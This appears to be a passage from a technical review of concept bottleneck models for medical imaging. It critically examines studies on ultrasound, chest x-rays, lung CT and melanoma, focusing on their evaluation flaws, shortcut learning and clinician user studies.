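Hosseinabadi and Sharifi say they kept each patient's images in one set, which would avoid the most obvious flaw, having images of the same child in both the training and test sets. However, they count every image as a separate case, so a child with 15 images has 15 times the influence of a child with one. Their accuracy is also per image, whereas the 2024 study's is per child.

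The result is also hard to interpret because the reported precision of 91.53%, recall of 89.80% and accuracy of 93.44% are consistent only if about 35% of the test images are positive. In the dataset, 66% of the children have appendicitis. The metrics may have been calculated with "no appendicitis" as the positive class, which accounts for 34% of the children, but the text describes the recall as sensitivity to appendicitis.

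Training also stopped when the validation loss no longer improved, yet the paper describes only a training set and a test set. If the test images were also used for validation, the result is too optimistic. The paper also doesn't mention removing the marks that doctors had placed on the original scans, including distance measurements. Marcinkevičs and colleagues painted over these marks. A network trained on images with the marks could learn to detect that someone measured the appendix, which is informative when appendix width helps define the label.

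The 0.95 is therefore not a reliable baseline for measuring how much performance the bottleneck loses. The black-box models in the 2024 study are a better comparison because they were tested on the same children, using the same prepared images. The best of them reached 0.76.

### Five BI-RADS terms in a bottleneck

*Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) describes a model that uses BI-RADS terms as its concepts. The data consist of 8,854 images from 994 women in a Hawaiian and Pacific Islands registry. The state's tumour registry recorded breast cancer in 249 of the women.

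The model has three stages, and each stays frozen while the next one trains. The first stage, a Mask R-CNN, is a network that finds and outlines objects, and it locates the lesion. The second stage predicts five BI-RADS properties. The third stage, the head, computes the probability of cancer from those predictions.

Bunnell and colleagues reduced each property to two values, one suggesting a benign lesion and the other covering everything else. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each property, for outlines whose intersection over union (IoU) with the radiologist's outline is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The last column gives the agreement between two radiologists as a kappa.

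| Property | Value suggesting a benign lesion | AUROC | Agreement between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Oval | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Orientation | Parallel to the skin | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Margin | Well defined | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Echo pattern | No internal echoes | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Posterior features | None | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Four of the five scores are far better than those for appendicitis. The exception is posterior features (how the tissue behind the lesion looks), which is also the property the radiologists agreed on least. Reducing it to two values may have made it harder to learn, because a dark shadow and a bright area behind the lesion both count as suspicious.

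Bunnell and colleagues compared three heads with a black box built on the same lesion detector. A program then corrected the wrong BI-RADS values, either minimally, by giving the right answer a probability of 0.51, or maximally, by giving it 0.99.

| Model | No correction | Minimal correction | Maximal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear head | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
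| Non-linear head with one unnamed unit | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |
| Black box | 0.850 | – | – |

All three bottleneck models have a higher AUROC than the black box, but the 95% confidence intervals, about ±0.03, overlap. The intervals may also be too narrow, since the 807 lesions in the main comparison come from at most 200 women. With a stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, the order reverses, with the black box scoring 0.876 and the uncorrected bottleneck models between 0.861 and 0.871. The data support the conclusion that the bottleneck reduces accuracy little, if at all, but not that it improves accuracy.

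According to the paper's abstract, corrections raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.885. In the results, however, the linear head's AUROC rose to 0.885 from 0.863 (or 0.861 with the stricter overlap), and 0.876 is the black box's score.

The maximal corrections made every model worse even though every corrected value was right, which is a warning for clinical use. Bunnell and colleagues point out that the head had trained on uncertain predictions, not on values as extreme as 0.99. On the logit scale, 0.51 is 0.04 and 0.99 is 4.6, so a minimal correction does little more than cancel the wrong evidence, while a maximal one can outweigh the other four properties. A radiologist who ticks "irregular margin" means that the margin is irregular, not that it has a 51% chance of being irregular. A hospital using this model would have to convert her answer into a moderate value before passing it to the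 head.

With the unnamed unit, minimal corrections had no effect at all. Bunnell and colleagues suspect that this head largely ignores the BI-RADS values.

### MedCBR: an explanation written after the diagnosis

In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of findings leaves out how clinicians combine them. Their system, MedCBR, adds the text of the BI-RADS guideline and a language model that writes an explanation.

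1. Before training, a vision-language model writes a report on each training image, using the image, the findings that a radiologist marked as present, the diagnosis and the guideline.
2. A CLIP image encoder trains on three tasks at once: matching images to their reports, predicting the findings and predicting the diagnosis.
3. For a new image, a separate reasoning model receives the predicted diagnosis, the predicted findings and the guideline, and writes an explanation.

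The model computes both the diagnosis q(h) and the findings g(h) from the image features h. A reasoning model then writes the explanation from the diagnosis, the findings and the guideline, so the explanation does not determine the diagnosis. Predicting the findings is a side task, like predicting the extra target in the knee study. Changing "spiculated margin" to "circumscribed margin" would change the explanation the radiologist reads but not the diagnosis. The prompt includes the instruction to explain the findings "assuming the diagnosis is correct".

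Two mammography examples from Harmanani and colleagues illustrate the result. In one, the classifier found several suspicious features but correctly predicted a benign lesion, and the text gave reasons why such features can be compatible with low risk. In the other, the classifier wrongly predicted cancer, and according to the text, the lesion's regular shape did not rule it out. Both texts sound reasonable, even though the second supports a wrong diagnosis. On bird photographs, the reasoning model's text sometimes contradicted the predicted attributes and once contradicted the predicted species, so the model can flag a conflict. But the scores below come from the classifier alone.

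The ultrasound images come from BUS-BRA, a set of 1,875 images from 1,064 patients with biopsy results. A radiologist labelled the images for 15 findings. The mammography set, CBIS-DDSM, has about 3,500 images and 31 concepts. Harmanani and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and kept each patient's images in the same fold.

| Model | Source of the diagnosis | Ultrasound AUROC | Mammography AUROC |
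|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Findings | 0.848 | 0.796 |
| Post-hoc CBM | Findings | 0.801 | 0.727 |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | Findings and image features | 0.870 | 0.772 |
| Label-free CBM | Text-derived concepts | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| AdaCBM, a label-free CBM adapted to medicine | Text-derived concepts | 0.879 | 0.756 |
| CBM with a CLIP encoder | Findings | 0.918 | 0.818 |
| The same, trained with the written reports | Findings | 0.920 | 0.831 |
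| Black box with a CLIP encoder | Image features | 0.935 | 0.824 |
| MedCBR without the reports | Image features | 0.936 | 0.832 |
| MedCBR | Image features | 0.942 | 0.840 |

MedCBR has the highest scores in the table, but the results also support using a true bottleneck. Giving the standard CBM a stronger image encoder raises its ultrasound AUROC by 0.07. With the reports added, it comes within 0.022 of MedCBR on ultrasound and 0.009 on mammography. Its diagnosis depends only on the findings, which a radiologist could correct. These scores are not comparable with those of Bunnell and colleagues, because their model has to find the lesion first, while MedCBR receives images already cropped to it.

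Harmanani and colleagues emphasise that MedCBR raises fewer false alarms than radiologists, with a specificity of 94.3% on ultrasound compared with 75.8%. It also misses more cancers, with a sensitivity of 82.5% on ultrasound compared with 93.9% for radiologists, and 78.7% compared with 90.8% on mammograms. A different cut-off would change the balance between false alarms and missed cancers.

A radiologist rated the explanations for 20 cases without knowing the true diagnoses. MedCBR scored 95% for interpreting individual findings on both ultrasound and mammograms. For combining the findings, it scored 98% on ultrasound and 88% on mammograms. MedGemma, a general medical model, scored 100% on both measures even though it detected only 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammograms. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that models can write more coherent explanations when they pick convenient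 findings that the image does not support. The ratings therefore measure how well an explanation follows BI-RADS logic and are weak evidence of whether the diagnosis is right.

### A bottleneck in stages

*I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) presents a model for checking the quality of fetal ultrasound scans. It adds another bottleneck before the usual one, which tightens the link between findings and label that MedCBR loosens. The study used 2,666 images of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone and of the mother's cervix. The model sorts them into eight classes according to what they show and whether they meet the standard for taking measurements.

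The first network outlines the organs. The second receives only the outlined parts of the image and predicts properties such as symmetry, angle and how clearly each organ is visible. The third computes the class from these properties. The three networks train independently on expert annotations, and a user can correct either an outline or a property.

Accuracy averaged over the eight classes was 66.5%, compared with 59.2% for a standard CBM and 58.8% for a black box with the same architecture. The gain comes mainly from rare classes, since overall accuracy was nearly the same as for the black box (88.6% against 88.2%).

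Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model predicts a property from the correct part of the image. They painted over one organ at a time with nearby texture, which should reduce its visibility score to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the umbilical vein, the average score was 0.02 in the staged model and 0.15 in the standard CBM. For the stomach bubble, the averages were 0.54 and 0.68 respectively, so both models often scored the organ as visible after it had been painted over. Outlining organs first reduces these errors but does not eliminate them, and it requires experts to draw every outline in the training data.

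## Chest x-rays and lung CT

The main archives of chest x-rays are too large for experts to label by hand, as they can with a few thousand ultrasound images. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, holds 377,110 images, and Stanford's CheXpert holds more than 224,000. Radiologists had already written a report on each examination, so most researchers use software to extract concept labels from the reports. Chest models therefore have far more training data than skin or ultrasound models, but many of their concept labels reflect what a radiologist wrote, which may not match what the image shows.

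### Findings extracted from reports

*Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024) uses the simplest extraction method, which is to search for phrases. A consultant radiologist read 100 reports and highlighted the phrases that would matter for a diagnosis, which produced 28 concepts. A program then searches the findings and impression sections of every report for these phrases, ignoring negated mentions such as "no nodule".

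Other tools differ mainly in how they process the text. The CheXpert labeller assigns 14 fixed labels. RadGraph uses a trained network to identify observations and body parts. Researchers can also ask a language model questions about a report, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", which lets them take their concepts from textbooks or journal articles.

All of these tools can misread a report. If a radiologist writes that last week's effusion (fluid around the lung) "has resolved", a program that recognises only "no" and "without" as negations will record an effusion. If she writes only "unchanged since yesterday", the program finds no phrase that names a finding and records every finding as absent, including those she can see. A program can also mistake "suspected pneumonia" in the patient's history for a finding, when it is the reason a doctor ordered the x-ray.

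The concept predictor learns the labeling software's errors as if they were correct labels. Testing does not reveal these errors because the same software usually labels the test images, so a model that reproduces a systematic error scores better than one that avoids it. To measure the effect of these errors, a radiologist would have to label a sample of images directly.

### When a concept already names the disease

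The 28 concepts in the 2024 study include "lung cancer", which is what the model is supposed to detect. The model's explanation for predicting cancer in one x-ray includes this concept. The radiologist later merged the concepts into six groups, one of which, "unremarkable", means a healthy scan. The model only has to distinguish cancerous from healthy scans, so this concept duplicates the label.

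With the six groups, the model reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a black box. But recognising an "unremarkable" scan is almost the same task as the black box performed, and both models used an Inception-v3 network. The bottleneck therefore probably did not cause the improvement, which may come from differences in training. The cancer label is also weaker evidence than a biopsy result, because it is CheXpert's "lung lesion" label, which software extracted from the reports.

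Fang and colleagues use a fixed rule that labels an x-ray abnormal if it has any finding, so the concepts define the label. Some RadGraph concepts name only a location, such as "left pleural". The pleura is the lining around the lung, and radiologists often mention it in reports because fluid has collected there (an effusion). A model that predicts an effusion from "left pleural" may have learned more about how radiologists write than about what an effusion looks like.

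Some overlap between findings and diagnosis is legitimate, as in the Kellgren-Lawrence scale for knees, provided a person can check the concept without first making the diagnosis. A radiologist can see that a heart is enlarged before deciding whether it is failing. But she can hardly confirm "infection" without having nearly decided on pneumonia, so correcting that concept amounts to entering the diagnosis herself.

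### Several small models and a remainder

Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, divide the x-rays among several small concept-based models, which they call experts. They used 220,763 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR and 107 RadGraph concepts, and kept each patient's images in one split. The procedure runs separately for each disease:

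1. They train a black box to detect the disease, then train concept detectors on its features. Only concepts with a validation AUROC above 0.7 go on to the next step.
2. They train an expert and a selector together. The expert predicts the disease from the concepts and expresses its reasoning as a logical rule. The selector uses the concepts to decide which x-rays the expert handles.
3. They subtract the expert's logit from the black box's and retrain the end of the black box to predict the difference, concentrating on the x-rays that the expert did not handle.
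4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the retrained network until the experts together cover at least 90% of the x-rays. The last network, the remainder, handles the rest.

The table gives the AUROC for each disease. Oedema is fluid in the lung, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.

| Model | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Oedema | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
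| Sequential CBM | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Experts, on the x-rays they cover | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Black box, on all x-rays | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The sequential CBM does much worse than the black box, even with 107 concepts. The experts seem to close this gap on the 90 to 97% of x-rays they cover. The x-rays left to the remainder are the hardest, and the original black box also does worse on them. On all x-rays, the experts and the remainder together score 0.91 for effusion, 0.78 for pneumonia and 0.90 for pneumothorax, each 0.01 below the black box.

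Unlike a side channel that contributes to every diagnosis, this design lets the doctor see whether an expert or the remainder handled a particular x-ray, so she knows which patients' diagnoses lack a concept-based explanation.

Ghosh and colleagues then adapted the Boston models for three of the diseases to images from Stanford. The Stanford images had disease labels but no concept labels, so they used the Boston model to assign provisional concept labels to the images it had diagnosed correctly. After five epochs of further training on 2.5 to 15% of the Stanford data, the experts outperformed a black box retrained on the same images by about 5% on average for effusion and enlarged hearts. They transferred only the first three experts for each disease because the later ones handle harder cases, so this comparison may again favour the experts.

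They also report that retraining took about 0.0065 trillion operations for the experts and 776 trillion for the black box. The smaller figure almost certainly excludes running the image network, which has to process every x-ray before an expert receives any concepts. No one checked the Stanford concept scores against a radiologist's labels, so the experiment tests only whether the diagnoses transfer, not whether the explanations do.

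### Building in what a radiologist knows

A classification head trained only on data can give weight to a concept that no doctor would consider relevant. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) train the model to prioritise the same concepts as clinicians. In tests on white blood cell and skin images, this improved classification on unfamiliar datasets whose images had been prepared differently.

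*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) presents XpertCausal, a model that estimates how likely each disease is to produce each finding, then uses those estimates to infer the diagnosis from the findings. This reverses the usual direction of the head, which maps findings directly to diseases. A radiologist rated the link between every disease and every finding as strong, weak or absent, and the model cannot use links rated absent.

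For a given finding, each disease j that is present has a chance ηⱼ of producing it, and a small "leak" covers all other causes:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Suppose pneumonia produces opacities (cloudy areas) with probability 0.5, a tumour produces them with probability 0.3, and the leak, the probability of opacities with neither disease, is 0.1. The probability of opacities is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 with pneumonia alone and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.685 with both diseases.

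Bayes' rule turns this around. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, none has a tumour and this patient has opacities, the probability of pneumonia is

0.2 × 0.55 / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.58

XpertCausal does the same with 11 findings and five diseases, which allow only 32 combinations, so it can consider all of them.

The data are 40,083 x-rays from MIMIC-CXR with their reports. The table gives the average AUROC over the five diseases and "no relevant finding". The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the disease occurs.

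| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Same model, all links allowed | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| Decision tree on the same concepts | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Black box | 0.683 | 0.038 |

The first three models share one concept predictor and differ only in the head, so the radiologist's restrictions seem to help, although a comparison with an ordinary linear head would have been useful. The lead over the black box is less convincing. Ghosh and colleagues' black box, with a different network and different labels, scored between 0.79 and 0.92 on diseases from the same archive. Even allowing for those differences, 0.683 still looks low.

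The data split may also inflate the results of all four models. The 2026 study kept one image per examination to avoid overlap between patients, but it does not describe splitting the data by patient, so a patient with several examinations could appear in both the training and test sets.

When the model could use every link, it learned one from pneumothorax to an "unremarkable" finding, with a strength of 0.46. Rafferty and colleagues call such links clinically implausible and use them to argue for the radiologist's restrictions. Extraction errors could produce the same link, since a report may call the heart unremarkable in one sentence and describe a pneumothorax in the next. If that is the cause, forbidding the link removes it from the model's head, but the concept predictor is still trained on the wrong labels. Rafferty and colleagues used phrase lists to extract both concepts and diagnoses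 from the same reports, because earlier work had found CheXpert's labels noisy. They give no error rate for their own lists.

### How a hospital or a patient's sex can stand in for disease

Suppose 80% of the patients x-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 20% at hospital B. Both hospitals mark the left side of each image with a letter, but in different typefaces. A network trained on images from both can be right 80% of the time from the typeface alone. At a third hospital with A's typeface and B's mix of patients, it would be right 20% of the time.

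A patient's sex can mislead a network in the same way. Breast tissue is visible on a chest x-ray, so if most of the sick patients in the training data are men, the network can learn to associate the absence of breast tissue with disease.

Koh and colleagues tested whether a bottleneck protects against such shortcuts in a toy experiment with bird photographs. They cut out the birds and placed each species on its own type of background. Every robin might appear against the sky, for example. In the test images, they changed which background went with which species. The black-box model then misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the three types of CBM.

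Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept predictor is trained on examples of it against many backgrounds. This protected the CBMs only partly, as their error still rose above the 20% to 24% measured on the original photographs, and their concept error roughly doubled, to about 7%. The researchers warn that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

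### KnoBo and the reversed shortcuts

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnoBo (knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks), a model that takes its concepts from medical literature. GPT-4 generates 150 yes-or-no questions about chest x-rays from articles retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research. A smaller language model answers the questions for MIMIC-CXR reports, and these answers are used to train one concept detector per question. A linear head then learns to predict the diagnosis from the detectors' outputs.

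A language model also chooses a preferred sign, +1 or −1, for every weight in the head. The penalty is the average distance between tanh(weight) and that sign. If the preferred sign is +1, the distance is 0.54 for a weight of 0.5 and 1.46 for a weight of −0.5, so the head learns to count a finding in the unexpected direction only if the training data strongly support it.

The researchers built a shortcut into the training data by drawing all the sick patients from one group, such as men, and all the healthy ones from another, such as women. In the test data, they reversed the groups. The table gives accuracy before and after the reversal for KnoBo and for a vision transformer trained as a black box. Both classes are equally common, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

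| Shortcut | Black box, same link | Black box, reversed | KnoBo, same link | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| Age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| Standing or lying down | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| Race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Source archive | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |

When the shortcut was the source archive, the black-box model went from almost always right to almost always wrong, because it had learned to distinguish the archives rather than healthy and sick patients. KnoBo performed well when the shortcut was sex or race, but it still did worse than guessing when the shortcut was age or position.

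The averages help to explain where KnoBo's robustness comes from. The last column gives accuracy on five chest datasets with ordinary random splits.

| Model | Same link | Reversed | Ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| Linear layer on frozen features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% |
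| Vision transformer trained on KnoBo's concept data, then a linear layer | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |

The transformer trained on KnoBo's concept data has no bottleneck, yet it comes within four points of KnoBo when the shortcut is reversed. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from learning the concepts on MIMIC-CXR, where the artificial link does not exist. The bottleneck more clearly helps accuracy on the ordinary datasets, where KnoBo leads that transformer by six points.

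A side channel that bypasses the concepts cancels the protection. The post-hoc CBM in the table has one, and although it used KnoBo's concept list, it scored almost the same after the reversal as the linear layer on frozen features. It had the best accuracy on the ordinary datasets, so a hospital that compared models only on randomly split data would choose it.

On skin images, KnoBo scored 70.5% after the reversal, compared with 47.6% for the vision transformer. When the shortcut was whether an image came from Barcelona or Vienna, KnoBo scored 77.5% and the transformer 10.0%. This robustness came with a larger loss of accuracy on ordinary datasets than it did for chest x-rays, with KnoBo scoring 78.1% and the transformer 84.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of training data for the concepts. No large archive of skin images comes with reports, so they had GPT-4V write the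 captions.

These tests are deliberately extreme in linking a disease perfectly to one group, which real training data rarely do. They show how a model fails when it relies on a shortcut, but they don't measure how often that happens in practice.

### When the concepts carry the shortcut too

A bottleneck does not help if the concept predictor learns the same shortcut as a black-box model. Suppose most patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain when they are x-rayed. A predictor for "absent lung markings", a sign of pneumothorax, could learn to detect the drain. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, and its explanation would list their lung markings as normal.

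Circular concepts make shortcuts more likely. In the bird test, concepts were less prone to shortcuts than labels because many species shared each concept. But a concept that belongs to only one disease appears with the same drains, typefaces and patients as the disease. Koh and colleagues add that concept accuracy can remain high on a validation set that contains the same accidental correlations, so a good score does not rule out a shortcut.

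A classifier can learn shortcuts even from accurate concepts. Older patients more often have a hardened aorta or worn vertebrae, and the heart tends to look larger when the patient lies down. A head trained on KnoBo's confounded data could use these findings to infer age or position, which may be why it did so badly on those two tests.

Logical rules can help people find shortcuts that a model uses. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the method from *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* to photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water. The rules showed that the model was using the background, and the researchers then removed its influence from the features. This works only if the concept list includes the shortcut, and a list of radiological findings normally has no entry for something like the typeface of a side marker.

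### Lung nodules on CT

The LIDC-IDRI collection of CT scans avoids the problems of report extraction because radiologists rated properties of the nodules directly, although some nodules have only one radiologist's rating. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) uses eight of these properties as concepts, including spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge), lobulation, margin, texture and calcification.

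The model examines a cube of 64 mm around the nodule and a larger one of 96 mm that shows its surroundings. It combines them into 256 unnamed features, from which it predicts the eight concepts. Two terms then determine the diagnosis:

logit = (term from the unnamed features) + gate × (term from the concepts)

The gate is a learned number between 0 and 1. The model learns to predict the share of radiologists who rated a property above each level, which preserves their disagreement. If four radiologists rate spiculation 2, 3, 3 and 5, the shares above 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25.

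The diagnosis label also comes from radiologists' ratings. A nodule counts as malignant if its average malignancy rating is at least 4 out of 5 and benign if it is at most 2. The study leaves out the 58.5% of nodules in between, which include the cases where a doctor would most want help. Since the same radiologists rated both the concepts and the malignancy, a strong link between spiculation and malignancy partly reflects how they judge nodules and does not establish which ones were cancerous.

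On 158 test nodules, the model's AUROC for malignancy was 0.94. The concept scores were less reliable. For the six properties rated from 1 to 5, the model's rating matched the radiologists' exactly in 46% to 65% of cases. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.19 for sphericity to 0.57 for subtlety (how easily the nodule can be overlooked).

To test what the unnamed path adds, Ali and colleagues trained versions without one of the two terms and compared them on 162 validation nodules. All of them correctly classified 92% of the malignant nodules at the chosen cut-off.

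| Version | AUROC | Benign nodules correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Concept term only | 0.944 | 80.7% |
| Unnamed term only | 0.953 | 91.2% |
| Both terms | 0.952 | 89.5% |
| Both terms, no training on concept labels | 0.906 | 72.8% |

Adding the unnamed path to the concepts raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 and avoided about ten false alarms among 114 benign nodules. Adding the concepts to the unnamed path did not help, but training on concept labels did, presumably by improving the shared features. Each version was trained only once, on a small set of nodules, so only the last row differs enough to be informative.

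In the full model, the concepts hardly affect the diagnosis. Ali and colleagues replaced the predicted concept values with zeros, with averages, with another patient's values and with the radiologists' own ratings. No diagnosis changed, and the malignancy probability changed by at most 0.0025 on average. A radiologist who corrected a smooth margin to a spiculated one would almost certainly see the same result. Ali and colleagues rightly describe the model as concept-guided rather than as a strict bottleneck.

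Ali and colleagues also tested the unchanged model on 536 nodules from LNDb, a separate dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the share of malignant nodules it detected fell from 87% to 64%. Of the 27 malignant nodules it missed, 24 had an average rating of exactly 4, the lowest that counts as malignant, and 20 had been rated by only one radiologist. The paper reports results for the concept-only version only on the validation nodules, so it is unknown whether a strict bottleneck would have performed better on LNDb.

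## What clinicians gain from concept explanations

A concept model can classify test images accurately and still be of little use to the doctor who reads its output. Papers on concept explanations often merge four claims: that explanations increase a doctor's trust in the AI, increase her confidence in her own diagnosis, make her diagnosis more accurate, and help her notice the AI's mistakes. Her trust and confidence could increase without her diagnoses becoming more accurate.

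To test any of these claims, researchers need to show doctors the same AI diagnoses with and without explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians instead predicted outcomes for lung cancer patients first alone and then with an AI and its explanations. Their accuracy in predicting disease control rose from 57% to 65%, but the AI's predictions alone might have produced the whole gain.

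Rating scales can measure trust and confidence. Borra and colleagues argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that ratings should rise when the AI is right and fall when it is wrong. Measuring accuracy requires confirmed diagnoses, such as biopsy results. To find out whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes, researchers have to count how often doctors overrule the AI when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right. The second count is needed because a doctor who rejected every diagnosis would catch every mistake.

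### Three rounds of melanoma diagnosis

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) recruited clinicians to diagnose the same lesions three times, and 116 finished, including 82 board-certified dermatologists and 33 in training. Each saw 14 lesions, seven melanomas and seven nevi, plus one repeat. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw the characteristics the AI had detected, named in words and outlined on the image. At least two weeks passed between rounds.

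The system was a true bottleneck. A ResNet-50 predicted characteristics such as grey patterns and white lines, and a fixed rule diagnosed melanoma if the network predicted two or more melanoma characteristics. Fang and colleagues used the same rule. The system's balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for a black box. However, the dermatologists who labelled the training images already knew each diagnosis, which may have influenced the characteristics they marked.

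| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

AI assistance raised clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Explanations added less than one more point, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. There was room for a larger gain, since clinicians who simply copied the AI would have scored about 81%.

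Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. Both increases are statistically significant but smaller than they sound. The averages in the table, calculated from the study's scores for certain and uncertain AI diagnoses, rose by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers presumably averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as −50%.

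Trust was also poorly calibrated. The display showed clinicians whether the AI had strong or weak evidence for a characteristic, yet their average trust was 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

The study provides no evidence that explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors. Clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses slightly more often when they saw explanations. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from −1 to +11 percentage points, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have made errors considerably harder to catch. Each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses. Some clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so agreement does not always mean that the AI misled them.

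More experienced clinicians seemed to benefit more from the explanations, though the overall correlation was weak, at 0.2. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the AI without explanations and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added.

### A small gain in the eye-tracking study

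*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find an improvement. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions with a plain AI and, at least two weeks later, the same lesions with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.29), about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The results were again mixed, with 34 dermatologists doing better with explanations and 20 doing worse.

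The explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues respond, citing radiology research, that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a dermatologist can get better at the task without remembering any particular lesion. A control group that saw the plain AI twice would show how much practice contributes. The same problem affects the trust and confidence ratings from 2024.

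The newer system predicted the diagnosis and the concepts in separate output layers, so it was not a strict bottleneck and the diagnosis did not depend on the displayed concepts. The AI was also more accurate than the 2024 version (86.5% versus 81%), the display showed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists had no ratings to fill in. Any of these changes could explain why the dermatologists' accuracy improved this time, so the result is not evidence that doctors benefit from having the diagnosis computed from the concepts.

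Eye tracking counted the dermatologists' fixations, the moments when their gaze rested on one point. With the plain AI, they averaged 14.2 fixations when they agreed with its diagnosis and 19.6 when they disagreed. In the second round, with explanations, they averaged 16.7 and 22.7. Fixations were therefore a little over a third higher when they disagreed, with or without explanations. The counts may have been higher in the second round simply because there was more on the screen to read.

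### Corrections without clinicians

In both melanoma studies, doctors could read the explanation but not change it. Searches of PubMed and of preprints since 2025 found no study in which clinicians corrected a CBM's concepts and researchers measured the effect on diagnosis, although one may exist. The closest experiments use recorded labels in place of a clinician.

*NeRD* (2026) calls one of its experiments "clinician intervention", but a program, rather than a clinician, inserted the recorded Derm7pt annotations. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. It could not have fallen, because the program inserted annotations only for lesions that the model had misdiagnosed. A real clinician doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong, and might change a correct one to an incorrect one. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* also simulates a clinician, by replacing every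 predicted concept with its true value.

*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) also tests false concept values. Correcting 18 concepts raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points to 82.8%, while wrong values made the diagnoses worse. The diagnoses therefore depend on the concepts, so a dermatologist's mistaken corrections can also make them worse. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) finds that the benefit depends on the task. True concept values raised the AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses. The paper calls for tests in which radiologists choose which concepts to review.

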